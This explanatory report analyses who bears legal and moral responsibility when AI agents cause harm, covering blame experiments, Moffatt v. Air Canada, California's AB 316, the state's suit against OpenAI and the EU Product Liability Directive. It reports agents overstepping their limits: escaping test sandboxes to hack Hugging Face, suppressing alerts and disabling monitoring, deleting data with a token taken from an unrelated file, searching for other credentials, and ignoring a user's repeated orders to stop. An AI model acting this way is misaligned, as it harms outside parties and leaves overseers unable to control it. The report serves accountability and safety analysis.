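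The artist in this story resembles an agent's user or deployer, and the technologist resembles its developer. Describing the AI as an agent therefore moved responsibility towards the developer, whereas critics of the word "rogue" fear that it moves responsibility away from the developer. The experiment concerned art, so the same effect can't be assumed after a cyberattack. However, some participants read that the picture had broken copyright law and led to a fine, and Epstein and colleagues found no sign that the wording affected them differently.

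A more serious difficulty is that the two versions differed in what the AI did as well as in how the text described it, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects. This distinction is central to judging the word "rogue". If an agent really did act independently, readers should take that into account, and only the effect of the word itself would be a distortion.

### Does blaming the AI let the company off?

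Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, studied how people assign responsibility for moral wrongs involving AI. In the first of three studies, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, and gave the AI less than 8 per cent on average. Participants also rated how humanlike the AI's mind seemed on a seven-point scale. Each extra point was associated with a share about 4 percentage points higher for the AI and about 3 points lower for the company.

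Those results are correlations, so Joo then ran two experiments that made the AI seem more human. In one, with 163 participants, the humanlike AI had a name, a height, a dog and a favourite film, and participants rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. In the other, with 101 participants, the humanlike AI was a fun-loving guitarist called Tony who could make intentional decisions, and participants again divided 100 per cent among the parties.

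| Party | Separate ratings, plain AI | Separate ratings, humanlike AI | Share of 100%, plain AI | Share of 100%, humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| Company's AI management team | – | – | 31.0% | 30.1% |

The AI received more blame in both experiments, but the company received less only when the shares had to add up to 100. This is weak evidence that people excused the company, because a participant who blamed the AI more and everyone else the same as before would still have to lower somebody's percentage. The statistical evidence for the decrease is also weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and the company's result had a p-value of 0.045. A two-tailed test would double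 this to 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The separate ratings are more informative, since they let participants blame one party without excusing another. On these, the company's blame rose slightly. The rise could be due to chance, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83, so a meaningful fall in the company's blame is unlikely. Joo, who warns against using AI as a scapegoat, acknowledges that the results depend on how one measures blame.

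Other studies also suggest that people can blame a machine without blaming the people behind it any less. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which a user, an AI system and sometimes a developer contributed to a harm. Including the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI, and participants held the developer responsible even when they saw the AI as a main cause. They seem to have shifted blame between humans more readily than between humans and machines. If that holds more widely, blaming a company is most likely to benefit the user, and the agent's part may make little difference to how much people blame the company or the user.

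The developer in these stories either ignored worrying test results for profit or ran no tests, and participants judged the two behaviours about equally. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes public opinion will reward careful testing, though the stories also differed in how much the AI did on its own.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined manipulative behaviour by chatbots. In a scenario where a model claimed authority it did not have, 22 participants blamed the company, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. Participants who had not noticed the manipulation, or who thought it normal, were more likely to blame the model or the user. People probably have to see that somebody made a design decision before they blame a company, and a report that mentions only the agent makes that decision harder to see.

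### What people gain by delegating to a machine

Participants in the earlier studies only judged stories, but those in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) made decisions about real money. The laboratory experiment involved 149 people at a German university in 2019. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was a person for 76 participants and an algorithm for the other 73. The algorithm made as many errors as the people in the room. Participants could also raise or cut the pay of the person who had chosen on their behalf by up to 40 units (€4), setting the amount in advance for each possible choice and outcome.

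| Who caused the result | Success: average adjustment | Failure: average adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own work (human delegate available) | +20.28 | +7.29 |
| Human delegate | +20.94 | +8.26 |
| Participant's own work (machine available) | +23.78 | +8.53 |
| Machine delegate | +27.00 | +12.96 |

After a failure, participants who had relied on the machine received 4.43 units (about 44 cents) more than those who had done the work themselves. Delegating to a person brought no clear advantage. After a success, delegating to the machine did not reduce what participants received. This pattern would suit a company that wanted to keep the credit for its agent's successes and avoid some of the blame for its failures.

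The evidence is weaker than it looks. The advantage of delegating to a machine was statistically significant (p = 0.041) and the advantage of delegating to a person was not, but Feier and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether the two differed. A rough calculation from their published figures gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the difference may well be due to chance. Participants also did not seem to exploit the advantage. They delegated to the machine 56 per cent of the time and to a person 46 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance too, and most of those who delegated expected their own answers to be wrong.

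The researchers deliberately avoided anything that might make the algorithm seem human, so it had no name, voice or personality. If the leniency was real, it did not come from humanlike language, and replacing "rogue agent" with "faulty software" might not remove it.

Blaming a machine may not satisfy people. Feier and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Danaher, who described a "retribution gap" in which people want to punish somebody for harm but a robot is not a suitable target. In their example, some Arizonans attacked self-driving cars after Elaine Herzberg's death and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with it. If people can blame only the machine, they can turn their anger on bystanders.

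*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier stage, when a person decides what to ask for. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. In two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, about 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine, the proportion who asked for honest reports depended on how they gave it instructions.

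| How the person instructed the machine | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of examples for training it | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The figure of 15 per cent depends on a strict definition of honesty. Köbis and colleagues counted participants as honest only if they set the dial fully to accuracy, so even one notch towards profit counted as partial cheating. But the main findings also held when the researchers measured how far the reports exceeded the rolls. They argue that a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without having to state it.

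The experiments measured cheating, not blame, but they suggest when people will be most tempted to use the excuse "the agent did it". Someone who only asked for more profit can call an agent's cheating rogue more easily than someone who explicitly ordered it, because the request for profit did not mention cheating. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to "respond how you want", which left few instructions for anyone to hold against them. That does not establish that the operator was vague on purpose, and most people who give an agent a broad goal want to save time. Investigators should still treat a vague instruction as a choice and ask what the person who gave it could have expected to happen.

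The language models also complied more often than people did. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language that amounted to full cheating, human assistants carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of them, even though refusing cost them money. The four models carried out roughly 60 to 95 per cent, depending on the task. These models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, so the rates may not apply to current agents. The results still show that an agent can cause harm by following instructions as well as by defying them, and "rogue" would be the wrong word for an agent that cheats because its user wanted it to.

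### How far the experiments carry over to courts and policy

None of these studies gave people different accounts of a real attack by an AI agent. Joo collected data in early 2022 and Epstein and colleagues published in 2020, before most people had used a chatbot, let alone an agent. Their participants, recruited online, read short invented or adapted stories about strangers. The effects were mostly small, and even the humanlike AI in Joo's final experiment received less than half as much blame as the company.

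Experiments may also underestimate how much calling an AI rogue protects a company from blame. They typically ask participants to judge the AI, the programmer and the company side by side, which reminds them that the company exists, whereas a headline about rogue bots mentions only the bots. *The Double Standard of Ownership* reports experiments in which people never blamed property that could act on its own more than they blamed its owner. But participants always judged the two together, and the paper notes that they might blame either one more if asked about it alone.

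A better test would give randomly chosen readers the same facts about the Hugging Face attack under different headlines, such as "AI agents go rogue", "OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face" and "OpenAI test leads to hack". Researchers could first ask who was responsible without offering a list, then ask readers to rate each party's responsibility and say how large any fine should be. They could also vary whether the agents had broken their instructions, to separate the effect of the word "rogue" from the effect of the facts.

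The wording of headlines probably matters less in court. Judges and jurors hear evidence about what a company knew and did, and lawyers for the injured party will name the company repeatedly. They also have to apply legal tests, which a rating from 1 to 7 does not capture. Jurors may still arrive with the impression that the agents were uncontrollable, but no study here measures whether that impression lasts through a trial. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, used a legal setting but not a trial. They gave 300 adults a story about an AI-assisted legal decision. Its three versions changed the AI's function, the human's authority and the human's chances to intervene all at once, so any of these could explain a difference in perceived responsibility.

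The word "rogue" could have more influence on policy, where people form views without hearing both sides. Epstein and colleagues warn against turning public opinion about responsibility directly into rules, but say it can help officials predict how people will react to a policy. The choice of word also suggests a remedy. A legislator who thinks the agents were uncontrollable may favour slowing AI development, while one who thinks somebody left a server exposed may favour security standards and inspections. The Hugging Face attack gives reasons to consider both.

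Molnar is concerned about who gets to make that choice. She argues that if the public accepts that only the companies can understand their systems, the companies will also decide what counts as a risk and when their safeguards are good enough. Her argument is strongest where outsiders depend on a company for the evidence. Because OpenAI had let METR read the transcripts, METR could challenge the company's first explanation of why the agents attacked.

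## How the law treats the defence that the AI did it

Companies blamed their software in legal proceedings before AI agents were common. The best-known case is a dispute over a few hundred dollars involving an airline's chatbot.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, and a page linked in the chatbot's answer gave the correct policy. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

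In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this a remarkable submission and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

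The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers never had to decide whether careful testing would have been enough. The facts were also simple, since a customer had relied on false information from the company's own website. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server raises harder questions about what its operator owed the stranger and could have foreseen.

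### What California's AB 316 rules out

California has put a similar principle into a statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to civil suits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The rule matters most in negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A careless defendant can sometimes escape liability by pointing to a superseding cause, a later event so independent and unexpected that holding the defendant responsible would be unfair. A stranger's crime is a typical example. Without AB 316, a company could have argued that its agent's decision to attack somebody was like a stranger's crime.

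The statute creates no new right to sue and preserves the other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Suppose a car rental firm that lost its bookings in the PocketOS deletion sued PocketOS in California.

| What PocketOS might argue | Position under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete the volume by itself | Barred |
| The firm would have lost the income anyway | Allowed, as evidence on causation |
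| Nobody could have expected an agent to use a token from an unrelated file | Allowed, as evidence on foreseeability |
| Railway ran the deletion without asking for confirmation | Allowed, as evidence of another company's fault |

The first and third arguments overlap, because an agent's autonomy is one of the main reasons its actions are hard to foresee. A good lawyer could present one as the other. AB 316 therefore helps a plaintiff most when the defendant knew of the risk. Each widely reported incident also weakens the third argument for later defendants.

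A company that shows another was also at fault may still have to pay the victim in full. If a jury assigned half the fault to PocketOS, 30 per cent to Cursor and 20 per cent to Railway, California law would generally let the plaintiff collect all the damages for financial losses from any one of them. That company could then try to recover the others' shares.

### California's case against OpenAI

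On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes it as the first suit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. No court has yet tested the suit's allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's own technical report strongly supports this argument, because it shows that staff restarted the tests on 7 July after agents had already taken over the package server.

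The complaint is less convincing about how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. It alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of this only after Hugging Face informed it. In OpenAI's published account, Hugging Face had announced an intrusion without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI made the connection after an alert on its own network. That would still be a serious failure of monitoring, though not the one the complaint describes.

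According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state's complaint also alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox again on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. The September incident supports the state's request for a court order, which depends on whether the danger continues, but it cannot show what OpenAI should have foreseen in July.

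#### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards and broke its own policies while assuring the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes with constant monitoring. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the complaint cites OpenAI's early October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

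This claim avoids most of the difficulties about autonomy, because it concerns what people at OpenAI said. The state has to show that the statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that anybody meant to deceive or that a particular customer believed the statements and lost money. OpenAI may reply that its statements described general aims, or that they covered its products and not its research, so the exact wording of each assurance will matter a great deal.

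#### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as blocking a road or polluting the air. Under California law, it must affect a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

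Courts have disagreed about how far the doctrine of public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend the doctrine to the marketing of opioids and threw out a $465 million judgment. The California decision helps the state, especially because it depended on what the companies knew.

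But lead paint was still on the walls of many homes, whereas OpenAI's agents had entered particular organisations' systems and then left. The state therefore has to rely mainly on risk to show harm to the public at large. It claims in its complaint that any service that uses a computer or the internet could be at risk in future. A judge may well find that too broad, since the same could be said of much ordinary security research.

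#### The 80 incidents

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, about a third of that total, when the state sued. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026) counts 28 on OpenAI's public log.

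The figure of 80 comes from the company's own reports to the state. It is not a count of successful attacks, since "lost control" could include an agent that left its sandbox and harmed nobody. The gap is therefore better evidence about disclosure than about harm. It may have an innocent explanation if OpenAI was still investigating some incidents or thought them minor, but the company would have to show that for each incident.

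The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

#### What the state wants

California is seeking an injunction to change how OpenAI tests its models, an order to end the alleged nuisance, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants a $2,500 penalty against each of the two defendants for every proven violation. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) says the state is also seeking damages, but the title of the complaint lists only penalties and equitable remedies, which are orders to do something, stop doing something, or return money.

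If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending per day to review its old logs. But judges can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson because the company had sent a very large number of misleading marketing communications about surgical mesh. The deception claim could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the hacking.

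The injunction probably matters more than the money. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), says a judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards. He also expects a fuller account of events to emerge through discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence. Discovery could cover OpenAI's handling of the warnings, which METR's investigation excluded. Myrow points out that an early settlement would keep much of this from the public.

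#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Myrow reports that he also denied stonewalling, said OpenAI had briefed the Attorney General's office several times, and said it had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. The state replies by citing the intrusion into the Medicare portal. That intrusion was serious, but on the evidence published so far it was much smaller than the Hugging Face attack, so it hardly contradicts his claim about severity.

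Other laboratories have the same problem, but that is a weak legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tugs had none, but the court said that a whole industry may lag behind what reasonable care requires. OpenAI can still cite its competitors' conduct as evidence of what was reasonable, though some of its own products already had protections that it left out of the test.

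None of this is the defence that AB 316 bars. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing after the attack that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". But OpenAI has not publicly argued that this frees it from liability. It is also unclear whether AB 316 would apply here, because the statute refers to harm to the plaintiff and the plaintiff is the State of California.

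OpenAI has made these points only in statements to the press. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint. The press had reported no formal answer or ruling by 22 November, when Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* covered Bonta's newsletter about the case.

### Other plaintiffs and regulators

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed its own suit on 29 September, seven weeks before the state did. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to stop further development.

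Advocacy groups face limits on suing that an attorney general does not. A private plaintiff can use California's Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property, and can sue over a public nuisance only if the nuisance harmed it differently from the general public. Federal courts also require a concrete injury. A group whose main complaint is that AI endangers everyone may therefore have its case dismissed before a judge considers the danger.

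Other states have moved more slowly. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that the state has joined a 15-state coalition seeking answers about the attack. Myrow says 15 states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, a sensible first step in any investigation that depends on logs.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation of the whole industry. It was first reported the day before California's subpoena at the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Such inquiries can take years. The FTC also has limited power to obtain money, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that it could not use its usual route through the federal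 courts to win refunds for consumers.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

Hacking is a crime, but California had to rely on unfair competition and nuisance. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Some of its offences cover reckless or accidental damage, but they still require a person to have intended the unauthorised access. On the published evidence, nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face.

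Some agents' output included statements that nobody had authorised the attack. If an employee had written this, it would be powerful evidence of intent. But a prosecutor cannot charge a model, and the law has no settled way to treat its output as the company's state of mind.

Prosecutors have other ways to convict a company, but each requires a person who committed or intended the crime. A US corporation can be guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job, at least partly to benefit the company. Someone can also be guilty of a crime carried out through an innocent intermediary, such as a child sent to steal, but only if they intended the crime. This rule would clearly cover an operator who tells an AI agent to break into a named company.

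Prosecutors might also argue wilful blindness, the rule that people cannot escape liability by avoiding knowledge of what they are doing. The Supreme Court said in 2011 that this requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI ran the test without its usual monitoring, but there is no sign that it did so to remain ignorant. Its conduct looks careless, perhaps reckless, but the statute requires more than recklessness for the access itself.

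The difficulty extends to civil claims. The Act lets victims sue only over conduct that would violate its criminal provisions, so Hugging Face would have to prove the same intent.

The argument could change if a company carried on after repeated break-ins. Criminal law often treats someone who is practically certain of a result as having intended it. On 7 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over one of its own servers, but that did not make it practically certain that they would enter someone else's. A company that restarted the same test today would be in a worse position.

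In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act. Any federal statute meant to close this gap has to replace intent with another standard. Making operators liable for whatever their agents did would give victims a simple claim, but it would also make hobbyists liable even if they had taken reasonable precautions. A recklessness test would be fairer to careful operators and give them a reason to document their precautions, but victims would have to prove what a company knew using records that the company holds.

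### The same attack under three civil claims

Hugging Face could instead bring an ordinary civil claim. Negligence, product liability and an employer's liability for its workers each treat the attack differently.

#### Negligence

The claimant has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss of a kind that the law compensates. American judges sometimes test reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size:

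B < P × L

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that restarting the test carried a 5 per cent chance of a break-in that would cost outsiders $10 million. The expected loss would be $500,000, and OpenAI should have taken any effective precaution that cost less. Moving the package server out of the agents' reach might well have been such a precaution, since OpenAI removed it afterwards. The probability is hard to estimate, but the agents' conduct in June had plainly raised it.

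Hugging Face would probably have more trouble proving a loss that the law allows it to recover. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a gas leak could not recover lost income through a negligence claim when the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. An intrusion may likewise cost a company money for an investigation and new credentials without damaging its property in the ordinary sense. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that running unauthorised commands on its servers damaged its property. OpenAI could also ask the court to reduce any damages because of the flaws in Hugging Face's software.

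#### Product liability

Strict liability for defective products does not depend on carelessness, so it would avoid most of the argument about what OpenAI's staff knew. Under one California test, once the claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

The doctrine is hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack, however, because it covers products that a company has put on the market. OpenAI was running the agents in a private test, and most of them used its unreleased research model. The doctrine fits the PocketOS deletion better, because Cursor and Anthropic had sold their products to the public. A claim could still fail, because courts have traditionally treated software as a service rather than a product in many settings, and strict liability usually excludes purely financial losses.

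American courts are still deciding how far product liability applies to AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot app over the death of a teenager. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state of Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, combines strict liability with negligence and public nuisance. That suit concerns harm from ChatGPT, which is in public use, so a win for Florida would not settle whether product liability covers research models.

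#### An employer's liability

An employer is liable for wrongs that its workers commit in the course of their jobs, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The obvious objection to applying this rule to an AI agent is that the agent is not a worker and has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a legal wrong for which an employer could be liable. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, takes the view that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense.

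A court or legislature could still extend the rule by analogy, and calling an AI agent "rogue" would then give companies little protection. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus although his employer had forbidden drivers to do so. The company was liable because he was still doing his job, even though he did it badly and against orders. An employer generally escapes liability only if the worker was pursuing his own purposes.

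OpenAI's agents had broken their instructions, but METR found that most were trying to complete the task OpenAI had set. If the law treated them like the bus driver, OpenAI would be liable. This would also help victims, because they would not have to identify a careless decision inside the company.

Holding a firm liable for its AI agent as an employer is for a worker would be harsh in some cases. An employer can interview a worker, check references and rely on the worker's fear of prison, while a small firm that buys an agent knows much less about what it might do. The supplier knows more, but the liability would fall first on the firm.

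### Terms that make the customer responsible

Suppliers often protect themselves further through standard contract terms that make customers solely responsible for how they use the product and for checking its output, and that cap the supplier's liability. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, limited its liability to $100 or the amount the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. A customer who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, regardless of the size of the loss.

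There is a reasonable case for such terms, because a supplier that charges $20 a month cannot insure every database its customers connect, and the customer decides what access to grant. But the terms make less sense when the harm comes from the model's tendencies, which the customer cannot change.

Contracts also bind only the people who agree to them. Hugging Face and Scott Shambaugh had not accepted any terms covering the agents that harmed them, and neither had the people who came to collect rental cars that PocketOS no longer had on record. Even between parties to a contract, California courts will not enforce a term that excuses a company's own fraud or wilful injury. AB 316 stops a company from blaming the AI in court, but it does not change who bears the loss under a valid contract, so the company can still argue that its customer agreed to bear the risk.

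### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has addressed the issue more directly by defining software as a product. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Component makers count as manufacturers, so the developer of a model could be liable alongside the company that built it into an agent. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

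A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product can learn or acquire new features after sale. Under the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which comes close to ruling out the defence that the AI did it.

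The manufacturer still has a defence, however, if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. A developer might use this defence for a new kind of behaviour, but could hardly use it for an agent that deletes a database, because many agents have already done so. Member states may remove the defence for some products.

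#### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the logs belong to the manufacturer. Under the directive, if the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.

The court must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The EU AI Act's requirement of human oversight for high-risk systems may become one of those safety rules.

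Even when the evidence is available, its complexity can make it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. In that case, the court must presume either point if the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. They matter for AI agents because even a complete log may not show why a model chose an action, and without the presumptions that uncertainty would favour the manufacturer.

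#### What it leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Financial loss alone does not qualify. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for professional purposes.

| Harm caused by a defective AI product | Would the directive cover it? |
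|---|---|
| A self-driving car kills a pedestrian | Yes |
| An agent deletes someone's private photographs | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| An agent deletes a rental firm's bookings | No, because the data are professional |
| Agents break into a company's servers | No, because a company cannot claim |
| An agent publishes an attack on a volunteer | Only for medically recognised psychological harm |

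The directive would therefore not have covered most of the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026, even if they had happened in Europe after it took effect. Businesses have to rely on contracts and each country's negligence law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

The directive gives individuals strong protection. A supplier cannot use its terms to exclude liability under it, so the $240 cap in the earlier example would not limit a claim for lost photographs.

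### Hilbert's five layers of human choice

Most of these rules still require someone to find the human decision behind an agent's action. Martin Hilbert, a communication and technology researcher at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a framework for this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It traces responsibility for an AI system's actions back through five layers of human choice.

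The approach suits the Hugging Face attack well, because OpenAI's staff made choices at every stage from training the model to restarting the test. Investigators who trace those choices are much less likely to blame only the agent, or only the last employee who could have intervened.

But showing that someone made a choice does not show that the choice was wrong. A court still has to ask what the person who made each choice could have foreseen, how burdensome a reasonable alternative would have been, and whether it would have prevented the harm. A framework in which every layer involves human choices could also bring back Nissenbaum's problem of many hands.

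The layers also often belong to different organisations. Tracing the PocketOS deletion through Anthropic, Cursor, PocketOS and Railway shows what each could have done differently, but a court also needs the companies' contracts and rules on comparative fault to decide how much each should pay.

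## Checks before actions that cannot be undone

In February 2026, Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of her emails. Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had told the agent only to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she said so.

In a post that Willison quotes, Yue explained that the same request had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the shortening of a long task record, and the shortened record left out her instruction to wait. By her account, the deletion was a system-level failure, similar to that of the invented storage agent that lost its line about backups.

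The lost instruction does not explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop. At 6 p.m. she asked it what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it kept issuing commands. These messages were new, so compaction had probably not removed them. If the model received them and carried on, this part of its conduct was rogue behaviour. But OpenClaw may have held them back until the model finished its current run of commands, and the published accounts do not show whether it did. Yue was also unsure of part of the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

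Yue finally stopped the agent by running to the computer and shutting down its processes. That worked because the operating system can end a program regardless of what the model produces. An instruction is text in the model's input, so it limits an agent only if it is still there when the model produces a command and the model follows it. A check outside the model is a rule in other software, such as the program that runs the tools or the email service, which blocks a forbidden action whatever the model outputs.

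The agent later apologised and said it had saved a new rule in its memory requiring it to show Yue its plan and get her approval before acting. A saved rule is still an instruction, though it may survive compaction better than a message does.

Many email services keep deleted messages for a few weeks, so Yue may have recovered hers, though the press reports do not cover this. If she did, this routine feature protected her better than anything she had told the agent.

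### Limiting what the agent can reach

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The deployer identifies the operations the task requires, issues a credential that allows only those, and cancels it when the task ends. Yue had asked for suggestions, so a credential that let the agent read her emails but not delete them would have been enough. Once she had seen the suggestions, she could have issued another credential for the deletions she approved.

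*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and agents should hand over tasks, extends this idea to agents that assign work to other agents. It recommends that an agent pass on only the access a subtask requires, so that a mistake or break-in at the end of the chain does limited damage.

Least privilege cannot prevent an agent from misusing access that its task requires. An agent that clears out old emails must be able to delete emails, and it may delete the wrong ones. A narrow credential also does not help if the agent can find a more powerful one elsewhere, as happened at PocketOS. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar incident inside the company, in which an agent met a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens.

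Separate credentials for test and live systems address a narrower problem, in which an agent changes a live system that it mistakes for a test one. The deployer gives an agent in the test environment a credential that the live servers reject, and stores the live credentials where the agent cannot read them. The model then doesn't have to work out which environment a command will affect, which agents often get wrong. Anthropic lists treating a shared resource as if it belonged to the test among agents' common honest mistakes, and its incident log includes an attempt to restructure a production database.

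The separation stops protecting anyone once the work moves to the live system. If an agent writes a faulty program that passes its tests, the deployer will install it on the live servers and give it whatever access it needs.

### Trial runs and delayed deletion

A trial run can mean using an agent on unimportant data first. Yue did this for weeks and admitted that it made her overconfident. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* describes the agent as gaining her trust on small tasks. A trial like this cannot reveal a fault that appears only under real conditions. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the agent could have worked there for a year without exposing the problem.

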